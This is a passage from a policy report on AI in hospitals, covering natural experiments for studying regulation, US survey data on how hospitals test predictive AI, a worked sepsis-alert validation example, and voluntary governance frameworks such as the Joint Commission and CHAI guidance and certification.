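General chatbots are different because a doctor can use one without the hospital's agreement. Legal caution may make this more common. If managers reject an approved tool for drafting notes because they aren't sure who would be liable, a doctor can still use a chatbot on a phone. The hospital's official adoption figures would then be low even though its patients faced more risk. No study described here measures how often this happens.

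Small hospitals probably wait longest to adopt AI. In the experiment with managers, planned adoption fell mainly in firms with revenue below $10 million. Most general hospitals earn more than that, so the result applies better to clinics and very small rural hospitals. Still, any hospital without a legal department has to pay someone each time it wants to know what the law requires, so the effect probably extends to some larger hospitals.

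Poor public hospitals are also slow to adopt AI, but missing rules are not the main reason. These hospitals often lack the money and digital records they would need under any legal system. A clear law might even widen the gap between them and better-equipped hospitals at first, because the better-equipped ones could respond to it more easily.

### Legal changes that could provide a proper test

Several recent and upcoming changes affect some hospitals or tools but not others, so researchers could use them the way Miller and Tucker used state privacy laws.

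| Change | Possible comparison | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| US state laws on disclosure and human review | Similar hospitals in states with and without a law | The laws differ widely in what they require |
| The FDA's lighter approach to some decision support, January 2026 | Tools it no longer intends to review and image-analysis tools it still reviews | Hospitals may not know which group a tool belongs to |
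| Italy's AI law, October 2025 | Italian hospitals and those elsewhere in the EU | The hospital duties are vague |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, January 2026 | Suppliers' sales to hospitals before and after | The grace period suspends many penalties |
| End of US model cards, December 2026 | Alerts from record vendors and alerts from companies that never had to provide cards | Hospitals can still ask for the information by contract |
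| EU product liability law, December 2026 | Countries that adopt it on time and those that are late | It covers only newly marketed products |

US states offer the best conditions for testing whether rules affect adoption, because their hospitals work under the same federal law, often buy from the same record vendors, and are numerous enough to find close matches. Researchers could compare hospitals in Texas with similar ones in a neighbouring state before and after the Texas law on diagnostic AI took effect. They could also check whether the Texas hospitals changed their use of scheduling software, which the law does not cover. If their use of diagnostic AI fell but their use of scheduling software did not, the law would be a likely cause.

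That would test the effect of a new duty, but the EU product liability law would be a better test of clearer liability, which 92% of governments in the WHO survey said would help. If hospitals have held back for fear of paying for a developer's mistakes, purchases of new AI should rise sooner in countries that adopt the law on time. If developers respond by raising prices or leaving smaller markets, purchases could fall instead. Researchers would need to record prices and withdrawn products as well as sales to tell which happened.

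The delay to the EU's high-risk rules is harder to use but would distinguish well between the two predictions. The European Commission was already moving to ease its AI rules when WHO/Europe published its warning in November 2025, according to Health Policy Watch's *European Commission moves to ease AI rules*. The delay postponed the cost of compliance but prolonged hospitals' uncertainty about exactly what the rules will mean. Adoption should have sped up after July 2026 if cost is the main obstacle, but not if uncertainty is. All EU members postponed the rules together, so their hospitals would have to be compared with hospitals outside the EU. Sales just before August 2028 could also be misleading, because developers have a reason to launch their models before the deadline to avoid the new duties.

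All of these tests need records of which tools each hospital uses, what it uses them for, and when it started and stopped using them. The WHO survey did not collect this information. The digital assessments that Victoria's public hospitals complete could come closer to providing it.

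## What do hospitals check when no rule tells them to?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI test at least some of it on their own patients, although no federal rule generally requires this. Hospitals that belong to larger groups test much more than independent ones. There is far less evidence about general chatbots, which doctors can use without telling anyone.

### What the national surveys found

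The best figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital technology. Paige Nong, a health policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, and four colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in *Health Affairs*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, 65% of more than 2,400 hospitals used predictive models. Of those hospitals, 61% tested the models for accuracy on their own data, and 44% tested them for bias, or whether they work less well for some groups of patients.

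In a September 2025 data brief, ONC reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Among hospitals using it, the share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% in 2023 to 71% in 2024, and the share that tested them for bias rose from 44% to 57%. About 58% monitored most or all of their models after installation.

Hospitals differ widely, which the averages don't show. The last three columns of the table below are shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI, and they appear to count only hospitals that checked most or all of their models.

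| Type of hospital, 2024 | Uses predictive AI | Tests accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a hospital group | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 44% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
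| For-profit | 69% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Belonging to a group matters more than size, probably because a small hospital in a group can use the group's analysts. The high figures among for-profit hospitals may have a similar explanation. Many belong to large chains, where one decision at head office can change the answers of dozens of hospitals.

However, independent and group hospitals are about equally likely to use predictive AI without thoroughly testing its accuracy. Of every 100 independent hospitals, about 37 use predictive AI and 15 test most or all of it for accuracy, which leaves 22 that use it without thorough testing. Of every 100 group hospitals, 86 use it and about 65 test most or all of it, which leaves 21. The main difference is that most independent hospitals have no predictive AI.

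Nong and her colleagues also found more testing at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that built their own models. Building a model takes similar skills to testing one.

### Why hospitals test some tools more than others

Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks were more likely to report testing them than hospitals that used models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong told the health policy podcast Tradeoffs (2025) that this may be because hospitals' legal teams and quality staff watch over clinical care and the FDA has rules for clinical tools, but nothing comparable exists for scheduling and billing.

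Hospitals seem to test the tools most likely to get them sued. This is reasonable, but the tools that receive less attention are spreading fastest. ONC found that among hospitals using predictive AI, the share applying it to billing rose from 36% to 61% in one year. A model that sends unpaid bills to debt collectors sooner can ruin a patient financially, even though, as Nong pointed out, it won't cause anyone to miss a sepsis diagnosis.

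Even wealthy hospitals organise these checks very differently. Nong had earlier interviewed leaders at 13 academic medical centres, where arrangements ranged from a standing committee that reviewed every AI tool to a single person who decided what to use. Only four of the 13 described considering fairness between patient groups.

### Why the published figures disagree

Publications based on the same survey report that 61%, 63% or 80% of hospitals tested their models for accuracy in 2023. ONC gets 80% by counting every hospital that tested at least a few of its models, and 63% by counting only those that tested most or all. Nong's 61% is close to the stricter count.

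Researchers also disagree about which hospitals count as users. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey as ONC but included hospitals whose models run outside the record system, while ONC left those hospitals out. It found lower rates, with 66% of users testing most or all of their models for accuracy and 53% for bias. About a third of users did not test accuracy, test for bias or monitor results for most of their models.

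Some models reported as untested may have been tested without the respondent's knowledge. In ONC's 2024 data, 82% of users tested at least some models for accuracy and 15% answered "don't know", so at most about 3% said they tested none. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's technology, and if that person doesn't know whether a sepsis alert has been tested, the nurses who rely on it probably don't either.

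Later publications sometimes omit these distinctions. Conteh and colleagues write that in 2024 only 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after installation, but that figure covers only hospitals that monitored most or all of it. About another 20% monitored some of it.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 81% of hospitals in the latest survey used some form of AI in 2025. Generative AI use reached 77%, more than double its 2024 level, mostly because of software that writes notes from recorded consultations. Predictive AI use was 69%. This doesn't show a fall from ONC's earlier figure of 71%, because the questions changed and ONC had excluded respondents who didn't know whether their hospital used predictive AI.

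Richwine and colleagues do not report how many hospitals tested their tools in 2025, although the questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), asked about this. It also asked how many tools came with information about their training and testing. Those answers could later help show what hospitals lost when the federal model card rule ended.

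All of these figures are self-reported, and the survey doesn't define an adequate test, so a hospital that compared a week of alerts with patient records can give the same answer as one that spent six months testing. A 2026 report by the Pittsburgh health system UPMC and the research firm KLAS still found significant gaps in validation and in hospitals' testing environments, according to the Williamsport Sun-Gazette's *AI adoption by health systems is outpacing governance, infrastructure and strategy* (2026).

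### How to test a sepsis alert

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that, before running a tool, a hospital specify which patients the tool is for, what benefit it expects, which failures it would not accept and when staff should not use the tool. The advice concerns tools for bowel and stomach disease, but it applies equally well to a sepsis alert. The hospital should also set its pass mark at this stage, since a poor result is easier to excuse once the software is paid for.

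Next, the hospital selects past patient stays and works out which patients had sepsis and when it began. Clinicians should make these judgments without seeing the alert's output. Billing codes are quicker to use, but they can miss cases and don't give the hour of onset.

Analysts then run the exact version of the alert that the hospital plans to use, with the same alarm threshold. For each prediction, the software should receive only the data that was available at the time. If a noon prediction uses a laboratory result from three that afternoon, the alert will look better than it is.

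Suppose the developer reports that the alert catches 80% of sepsis cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients, in data where 10% of patients had sepsis. The hospital tests it on 5,000 stays, but only 2% of its patients have sepsis. The numbers below are hypothetical, with at most one alarm per stay.

| Per 5,000 stays | Developer's data | Expected at this hospital | Found at this hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
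| Sepsis cases | 500 | 100 | 100 |
| Cases caught | 400 | 80 | 60 |
| Cases missed | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| False alarms | 450 | 490 | 490 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% | 11% |

A hospital can calculate the second column without a test, using the same arithmetic as in the earlier tuberculosis example, and will find that about six in seven alarms are false. The third column requires a test, which in this case shows that the alert also misses twice as many patients as expected.

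Accuracy still doesn't show whether the alert helps. If doctors had already ordered antibiotics for 35 of the 60 patients before the alarm went off, staff learned something new from only 25 alarms, or one in every 22. If a nurse needs 15 minutes to check each alarm, each useful warning takes five and a half hours of nursing time. Many hospitals would accept that for a disease as dangerous as sepsis, if the warnings lead to faster treatment. A hospital that had required the alert to catch 70% of cases should reject it, or lower the alarm threshold and accept more false alarms.

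The hospital should then repeat the count for different groups, such as older patients, women and people who speak little English. If the results are acceptable, it can run the alert in the background on current patients, then on one or two wards where staff see the alarms. The ward trial can show whether nurses respond to the alarms or have started to ignore them.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals keep testing a tool after installation, tracking how often staff override it as well as its accuracy, because a tool can remain accurate overall while getting worse for one patient group. It also advises hospitals to require approval for each software update and to keep the ability to restore the previous version.

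### The cost of testing and who can pay

In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen says people at major hospital systems told him that properly vetting a complex new algorithm and its implementation can cost $300,000 to $500,000. This second-hand figure is the only published cost estimate among these sources. A simple comparison with past records should cost much less, but someone still has to extract the data and review the cases.

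If 20 hospitals in a group share a $400,000 evaluation, each pays $20,000, plus the cost of checking the tool on its own wards. An independent hospital has to pay the full amount or buy the tool untested. This difference may explain much of the gap between group and independent hospitals in ONC's figures.

Cohen and colleagues discussed voluntary guidance from the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They consider the guidance a good start, but it leaves most of the work to individual hospitals. Most US hospitals are small community hospitals, and Cohen thinks many that took the guidance seriously could not carry out the recommended testing and monitoring, so they would have to decide whether to use AI at all. If they decided against it, their patients might never benefit from tools that developers had trained partly on those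 patients' data.

Small hospitals also have too few cases to measure an alert's accuracy precisely, a problem that money can't easily solve. In the example above, the alert caught 60 of 100 cases, so its true detection rate is probably between 50% and 69%, and the hospital can be fairly confident that it falls short of the promised 80%. A hospital with 1,000 stays a year would see only 20 sepsis cases. If the alert caught 12 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. The hospital would need five years of records to reach 100 cases, and a patient group that accounts for a tenth of its cases would supply only two a year, too few for the hospital to test for bias by itself.

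This is a strong reason for hospitals to share data and results, which Cohen also favours. He calls it a waste to repeat the same evaluation in many places without sharing what people learn. Under President Biden, the federal government planned to work with private "assurance labs" that would test algorithms to agreed standards. Cohen says the Trump administration agrees there is a problem but dislikes this solution.

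The main objection to central testing is that AI performs differently from one hospital to another, depending on staff, training and resources. Cohen accepts this, but a central laboratory could still test the software on pooled data and give small hospitals a standard method for a shorter local check. These hospitals would then only need to look for large problems, such as missing laboratory data, which take fewer cases to detect.

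This help would need funding. Nong proposes support for AI similar to the regional centres that helped poorly resourced organisations install electronic records. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could provide support. In *AI use is growing in healthcare*, Taylor (2026) reports that an Oklahoma researcher also argues for investing in hospitals that can't afford to evaluate AI safely.

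Nong accepts that poor hospitals could be better off without AI tools if the models are bad, but says these hospitals face "two bad choices", since they can either use tools they can't check or give up the possible benefits. Many already use generative AI that they can't check. Richwine and colleagues compared otherwise similar hospitals and found that critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly remote, were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive AI, but found no clear difference for generative AI.

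### Chatbots that nobody approved

Hospital surveys don't reliably measure doctors' private use of chatbots, because the technology chiefs who answer them can report only the tools they know about. Surveys of doctors would measure it better, but only if they separated private chatbots from AI scribes and other tools that hospitals have approved.

Hospitals' official use of generative AI is still uneven. HIT Consultant (2026) cites a Deloitte survey in which about 30% of health systems ran generative AI at scale in selected areas, and only 2% ran it across the whole organisation. Many doctors therefore work in departments where the hospital offers no generative AI tool or has only begun to try one.

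Clinicians outside the United States also use general chatbots. According to *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, surveys show that health professionals worldwide have used ChatGPT to write material for patients and to help with diagnosis and treatment decisions. These surveys don't establish which country has more unapproved use, because researchers would have to ask the same question about permission in each country to compare them.

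Some hospitals refuse to allow certain uses of AI. Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI tools health systems still won't deploy* that technology chiefs at Mass General Brigham, Reid Health and other health systems have done this. Such a refusal keeps a tool off the hospital's own systems, but it can't stop a doctor from opening a chatbot on a personal device.

Other hospitals sort requests by risk. *The AI and data rules CIOs won’t leave behind in 2026*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a health system that gives products from trusted vendors a quick review and sends riskier tools for a full evaluation. The quick review makes staff less likely to bypass the process. But hospitals still need to test trusted vendors' products locally, as the uneven results of Epic's sepsis model show.

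A hospital can also supply an approved chatbot. One hospital's internal medicine division gave clinicians ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for organisations, for two months and studied their use of it through anonymous surveys. Supplying a chatbot is probably the most promising response, because a doctor with a convenient approved tool has less reason to use another one. The hospital can also negotiate what happens to patient data and train staff on a single product.

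A hospital still has to test its chatbot. This is harder than testing a sepsis alert, which either goes off or doesn't, because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The hospital could take 100 past cases with confirmed diagnoses, ask about each one several times, and have doctors grade the answers without knowing which version produced them. To look for bias, it could change only the patient's race or sex and compare the advice. It would need to repeat the test whenever the supplier changed the underlying model.

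The 2025 hospital questionnaire gives the "usefulness of generated text" as an example of how to measure generative AI's accuracy. Usefulness is easier to ask about than correctness, but a busy doctor can find a summary useful without noticing an error in it.

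## What do the voluntary frameworks ask, and why would a hospital comply?

The main voluntary frameworks recommend that hospitals put someone in charge of AI, test and monitor their tools, train staff and report errors. They rarely specify how accurate a tool must be. Hospitals face no direct penalty for ignoring them, but may comply to protect their reputation, to have evidence of reasonable care if a patient sues, or to prepare for when those who pay for care require it.

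### The Joint Commission guidance

The most detailed US guidance for hospitals starts with *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, an eight-page document that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) published in September 2025. They drew on a survey of hospitals that the Joint Commission accredits and on older frameworks, including one from NIST, the US standards agency.

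The guidance covers clinical and administrative tools, both predictive and generative, including a hospital's sepsis alert, official chatbot and billing software. It is meant for organisations that use AI, not for developers, and it does not establish whether any particular tool works.

Its seven elements are governance, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, safety event reporting, risk and bias assessment, and training. Suppose a hospital applies them to the sepsis alert from the earlier example. The developer says the alert catches 80% of cases, but at this hospital it would catch only 60%.

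For governance, the hospital gives a new or existing committee formal responsibility for AI and names at least one person with technical expertise to lead the work. The board receives regular updates. The committee's responsibility includes AI embedded in other products, so it should notice when a records vendor adds a sepsis alert in a routine update, even if nobody at the hospital decided to buy one. The hospital chooses who sits on the committee and how much evidence to require before approving a tool.

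The privacy element leaves more to the hospital's judgement. Joint Commission and CHAI recommend telling patients "when appropriate" if AI directly affects their care, and obtaining consent where relevant. A hospital that told every patient on the ward about the alert and one that told none could both argue that they had followed the guidance.

The data security element is more specific, though nothing in it would reveal that the alert misses cases. The hospital encrypts patient data, restricts and audits access, tests its systems for weaknesses and plans its response to a breach. Its contract with the vendor should limit what the vendor may do with exported data, forbid it to re-identify patients and let the hospital audit it. The contract could also settle who may use the results of the hospital's own tests, in case the hospital wants to share them.

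Monitoring is the element most likely to reveal that the alert catches 60% of sepsis cases. Before buying the alert, the hospital asks how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will validate it on a sample that resembles the hospital's patients. Once the alert is running, the hospital tests its performance regularly, and more often than it would test administrative software, because the alert influences treatment. The vendor should tell the hospital about updates, which may call for an extra check. The hospital would find the 60% figure by comparing alarms with confirmed sepsis cases, but not from a dashboard that shows only the number of alarms.

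The guidance doesn't specify what the hospital should do about that result. It sets no minimum detection rate, number of cases or testing interval. A hospital could decide that 60% is good enough because its nurses previously caught fewer cases on time, or it could switch the alert off.

The frameworks also ask hospitals to report failures. If a patient dies of sepsis after the alert failed to go off, the hospital records this as a safety event and sends the details, without names, to an independent organisation that looks for patterns across hospitals. One such organisation, ECRI, opened its network to reports about AI in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Reporting could warn other hospitals that use the same alert, but only if someone first realises that it should have gone off. A nurse who never saw an alarm has no obvious reason to blame the software,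 so the hospital would probably have to review its sepsis deaths to find these cases.

The hospital also checks for bias before it starts using the alert and afterwards. The guidance gives the example of a tool developed with data from mostly young, healthy patients, which may perform worse for older ones. A comparison by age could show that most of the missed cases are in patients over 75. The hospital decides which groups to compare and how large a difference is acceptable. This element of the guidance uses the words "when possible" three times. That is realistic for a hospital with two sepsis cases a year in a particular group, but a larger hospital could use the wording as an excuse to skip these checks.

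The last element is training on each tool's proper use and limitations. In the earlier liability example, the lack of an alarm reassured the nurse. Training could have helped by explaining that a patient may have sepsis even when no alarm sounds.

A hospital could therefore follow all seven elements and still use an alert that misses 40% of cases, but the hospital and its nurses should at least know that it does. Article 26 of the EU AI Act doesn't guarantee this, because it lets the developer's instructions largely determine what hospitals monitor. But EU hospitals will have to report serious incidents to an authority, while US hospitals that follow the guidance mostly choose whether to report. Device law imposes separate reporting duties.

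### From guidance to certification

On 27 May 2026 CHAI (2026) released eight playbooks that turn the guidance into more detailed steps. More than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. The playbooks cover AI policy, organisational structure, resources, the life of a tool from planning to retirement, risk, data, outside suppliers and training.

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for small clinics, outlines how a clinic should test a tool before it goes live. The clinic checks the tool's local performance "when applicable", runs it silently on current patients and then tries it on a small scale. Later, the clinic audits the tool to decide whether to keep, adjust or retire it. For the sepsis alert, the silent run would probably reveal the 60% detection rate before any nurse relied on the alert.

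CHAI also offers a tool for rating the risk of AI systems such as a sepsis alert. The alert is high-risk for closeness to patients, because a clinician uses it as part of a wider judgement, and for data transparency if the vendor shares nothing about its training data. But it is low-risk for human oversight if a nurse always reviews an alarm before acting on it. That rating is misleading because the most dangerous failure is a missing alarm, which leaves the nurse nothing to review. Other parts of the tool, such as the consequences of failure and the time left to correct an error, could make up for this if the hospital gives them enough weight.

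The Joint Commission launched its AI certification on 1 June 2026. It covers five areas: governance, data management, reducing risk and bias, monitoring, and transparency and training. Any healthcare organisation can apply, even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certificate applies to the organisation and does not validate its AI tools.

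The Joint Commission designed the certification to suit both major health systems and small rural clinics. In an interview for *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), the Commission's leaders said that the requirements are not prescriptive and that hospitals decide which of their tools need governance. This flexibility helps small organisations, but a hospital could leave out a risky tool. 2 Minute Medicine, a medical news site, expects certification to push hospitals to keep an inventory of their AI, which would make such omissions easier to spot.

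Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey, was the first organisation to earn the certificate, in July 2026. The news site Healthcare Dive reports that the process took three weeks, but the health system had already been using its own AI governance framework for four years. The short review could mean the applicant was well prepared, the review was light, or both. In its announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) lists the areas the Joint Commission evaluated but gives no error rates for any tool.

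More than 22,000 organisations would be able to apply for the certification, according to the trade magazine 24x7. Brian Anderson, who heads CHAI, said in August that many of its member health systems were preparing to apply. It is unclear how many have since earned the certificate.

Hospitals can also choose another scheme, such as the AI programme run by URAC, a different US accreditation body. Gaikwad (2026) describes going through it in *Under the Microscope*. Competition may improve the schemes, but a hospital that mainly wants a certificate to show patients has a reason to pick the easiest one.

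### WHO, FUTURE-AI and ISO/IEC 42001

The World Health Organization has published three main documents on AI in health, mostly for governments and developers. Its 2021 guidance on ethics sets out six principles: protect people's autonomy, promote their well-being and safety, make AI transparent, hold someone accountable for it, ensure fairness, and keep it responsive and sustainable. A hospital board could adopt all six without changing how staff use the sepsis alert.

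WHO's 2023 document on regulation is more practical. It covers documentation, risk management, validation, data quality, privacy and cooperation between the parties involved. A health ministry could use it as a checklist when writing device rules, and a hospital in a country without such rules could use it to decide what to ask a vendor.

The third document, from January 2024, covers large multimodal models, which can take in text, images and other data and include the models behind general chatbots. It contains more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers. WHO wants governments to assign a regulator to assess these models for health uses, and to require independent audits after release if companies deploy them on a large scale. It advises providers not to use a model in unsuitable settings, and warns that clinicians may overlook errors because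 they trust the software too much. This advice applies directly to the doctor who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis, but the strongest recommendations depend on governments making them law.

FUTURE-AI, which Karim Lekadir and colleagues published in the *BMJ* in 2025, is a consensus guideline by 117 experts from 50 countries. It has 30 recommendations under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. Universality means that a tool should work outside the place where it was developed, and one recommendation under this principle is to evaluate the tool locally. Its standards are higher for tools that are ready for use than for early research.

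FUTURE-AI is mainly for people who develop and evaluate AI, so it is most useful to a hospital that builds its own tools. A hospital that writes its own sepsis alert under the EU's in-house exemption won't have a notified body to review its methods. It could use the guideline's recommendations on external data, logging and regular audits to do part of that review itself.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within any organisation, including a hospital. To comply, the organisation writes an AI policy, assigns roles, assesses risks and effects on people, audits itself and corrects what it finds. An outside certification body can then check whether it does these things. Certificates usually last three years, with yearly checks in between.

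*Regulatory ecosystem for Artificial Intelligence in the Healthcare Sector* (Kohan, 2024), a paper for CLIAS, the Argentine centre mentioned earlier, distinguishes ISO/IEC 42001 from ISO/IEC 25059, which concerns the quality of an AI product. The difference matters to a hospital choosing a vendor, because an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence that a company manages AI in an orderly way but does not show that its software is accurate. Net Health, a US health software company, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certification in June 2026 (Net Health, 2026). The certified organisation also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so a buyer should check that it applies to the relevant product.

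| Framework | Who wrote it | Whom it addresses | Can an outsider verify compliance? | What happens if a hospital ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI guidance | US accreditor and a coalition of health systems, companies and others | Organisations that use AI in healthcare | Yes, through the certification | No penalty, but no certificate |
| WHO guidance | United Nations health agency | Mostly governments and developers, some advice for providers | No certification | Nothing, unless a government turns it into law |
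| FUTURE-AI | 117 experts from 50 countries | Mostly developers and evaluators | No certification | Nothing |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | International standards bodies | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | Yes, through certification bodies | No penalty, though a customer may ask for a certificate |

### The menu for Latin America

Kohan's paper covers the choice from a government's side. It offers Latin American governments a menu of two hard options and seven soft ones, which they can combine:

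| Option | Type | Kohan's example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single AI law | Hard | EU AI Act | Slow to pass and hard to adapt |
| Rules for one sector | Hard | New York City's law on automated hiring tools | Gaps and inconsistencies between sectors |
| Codes of conduct | Soft | G7 code for AI developers | Uneven compliance; companies may use them as marketing |
| Technical standards and certification | Soft | ISO/IEC 42001 | Cost for small companies |
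| Ethical guidelines | Soft | UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics | People interpret the principles differently |
| Self-regulatory agreements | Soft | A Spanish university's declaration on AI in education | Members may not comply |
| Forums of companies, academics, governments and others | Soft | Santiago Declaration on ethical AI | Rich participants may dominate |
| Alignment with international ethical frameworks | Soft | A UN report on governing AI | Global principles may not fit local conditions |
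| Regulatory sandbox | Soft | Spain's AI sandbox | Large companies may get most of the places |

The menu is useful for a health ministry that thinks it must either pass a law or do nothing. But none of the nine examples is specific to healthcare, so the paper can't show which options have changed what hospitals do. It also doesn't suggest where a ministry with few staff should start. Hard and soft law sometimes overlap. A sandbox, for instance, often needs a statute that lets the regulator relax its usual rules, as in Russia.

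Some of the weaknesses in the table also apply to the US schemes. A certificate can be good marketing even if little changes on the wards, and the Joint Commission charges hospitals for its certificate according to their type and size. Kohan recommends external oversight of self-regulation for this reason, and also suggests a shared database of AI failures, which would give hospitals more concrete lessons than principles do.

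### How voluntary frameworks gain force

A voluntary framework can become hard to refuse if someone with power over a hospital starts to require it. In the United States, accreditation is the clearest way this could happen. Medicare accepts Joint Commission accreditation as proof that a hospital meets most of its conditions for payment, so a hospital that loses accreditation must satisfy government inspectors instead or risk losing much of its income. A hospital can keep its accreditation without the AI certification. If the Joint Commission moved the main AI requirements into its accreditation standards, most US hospitals would have to take them seriously.

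Medicare has made voluntary certification binding in practice before. Its interoperability programmes did this for the federal certification of health record software and the model card rule that comes with it.

Payment for a particular product can also come with conditions. In 2020 Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra per patient for using software from the company Viz.ai that checks brain scans for signs of stroke. Medicare based this decision on the product's novelty, cost and clinical benefit, not on how each hospital supervised it. An insurer or government could also require supervision, for example by paying for a sepsis alert only in hospitals that had tested it on their own patients.

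Hospitals can make a framework's voluntary advice binding on vendors by writing it into purchase contracts. CHAI's playbook on outside suppliers includes example AI contract addendums from Mercy and Kaiser Permanente, two large US health systems. Once a vendor signs one, a court can enforce it. A hospital could use an addendum to replace the federal model cards. CHAI acknowledges that small health centres have limited power to negotiate, so they may have to accept the vendor's standard terms.

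Liability insurers could do something similar by asking how a hospital tests its AI before setting a premium or agreeing to coverage. Many cyber insurers already expect customers to protect accounts with more than a password. This approach would work better for AI if insurers knew which precautions reduce claims, but so far there have been few claims to learn from. An insurer may therefore ask for a certificate because it is easy to check.

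Professional bodies influence the clinicians who use the tools. In 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) started a scheme in which radiology sites attest to their own compliance, as its *ARCH-AI Can Help Radiology Sites Safely and Effectively Implement AI* explains. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in the scheme, an average of about 44 per system, so the participants were mostly large groups. In 2026 ACR adopted a practice parameter, a professional guideline, on how imaging facilities should introduce and maintain AI.

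The college is now moving from self-attestation to outside checks. In December 2026, it launched an accreditation programme that will evaluate how radiology facilities govern, deploy and monitor AI (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world’s 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*). The programme starts with 10 pilot sites in 2027. Accreditation may eventually matter more for the chest-CT triage tool than the Joint Commission's certificate, because the reviewers will focus on radiology.

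Since 2012, Medicare has paid for CT and MRI scans at imaging centres and doctors' offices only if the ACR or another approved body has accredited the facility. This rule doesn't apply to hospitals or require AI accreditation, but it shows how Congress can use a professional body's scheme without writing the technical standards itself.

### Reasons to comply without pressure

Some hospitals want a framework even if nobody requires one. Aaron Miri, chief digital officer of Baptist Health, said his organisation had long awaited the Joint Commission's certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. A shared framework saves each hospital from inventing its own policy and gives an AI committee something to cite when it turns down a tool that a senior doctor wants. It may also help staff, since only 27% of clinicians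 knew how their organisation was handling AI governance, according to a report by the publisher Wolters Kluwer cited in Healthcare Dive.

Reputation matters too, especially for hospitals that compete for patients. Hackensack Meridian Health called its certificate a recognition of its national leadership. The first hospital to earn a certificate gets the most publicity, but if most competitors eventually have one, a hospital without it may have to explain why. The law firm Baker Donelson expects organisations without a comparable framework to face more scrutiny, and it suggests that certification could serve as evidence in court.

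Hospitals and developers may also hope that voluntary rules will make laws unnecessary. In their guidance, Joint Commission and CHAI argue that voluntary reporting will reduce the potential for "stifling regulatory burden". This gives the industry a reason to keep the requirements light, but also to make the frameworks credible, since a serious scandal at a certified hospital would strengthen the case for a law.

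These reasons are strongest for large health systems. Hackensack Meridian Health already had a governance framework and a team that evaluates tools, so certification mostly confirmed existing work. An independent hospital might have to hire people before it could apply. CHAI offers free templates and advice on sharing services with other organisations to help, but staff still have to compare alarms with patient records. Without extra money or staff, a small hospital might reasonably adopt the policy and training parts first and postpone the local test, even though only the test would show that its sepsis alert misses 40% of cases.

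## Do voluntary frameworks work without enforcement?

Voluntary frameworks seem to change little unless somebody outside the organisation checks the results or controls something it needs, such as payment, insurance or a licence. Most of the evidence comes from other fields, because nobody appears to have compared patients in hospitals that do and don't follow an AI framework.

### Speed, expertise and cost

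Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, has argued for voluntary frameworks for years. In *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he calls them a second-best solution that is often "the only game in town". AI develops faster than agencies can write rules, many of its risks fall outside any agency's powers, and governments hesitate to burden a technology in which they compete with other countries. A professional body can publish and revise guidance without formal rulemaking.

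The US guidance for hospitals supports the claim that voluntary frameworks can move faster than laws. The Joint Commission and CHAI went from an eight-page document to detailed playbooks and a certificate in under nine months. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, but hospitals' duties for AI in medical devices don't start until August 2028. Voluntary projects can also stall, however. Marchant mentions a robot ethics charter that South Korea's government began in 2007. Twelve years later, there was still no final version online.

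Supporters also say that voluntary rules let regulators learn before they commit themselves. England's Care Quality Commission used a sandbox to study AI for triage and diagnosis with the people who make and use it, and found that it wasn't collecting the information it needed to judge such services. But regulators learn this only if they look. If hospitals report nothing back, a framework's drafters can revise it every year without knowing whether tools such as sepsis alerts have improved.

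Voluntary rules can spread easily between countries because no parliament has to adopt them, but there are now a great many. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites a collection of more than 1,400 AI standards from four standards bodies, and warns that overlapping schemes add audits and other compliance work as they compete for customers. A vendor that sells in ten countries may prefer obtaining ten certificates to complying with ten statutes, but it still has to pay for the certificates.

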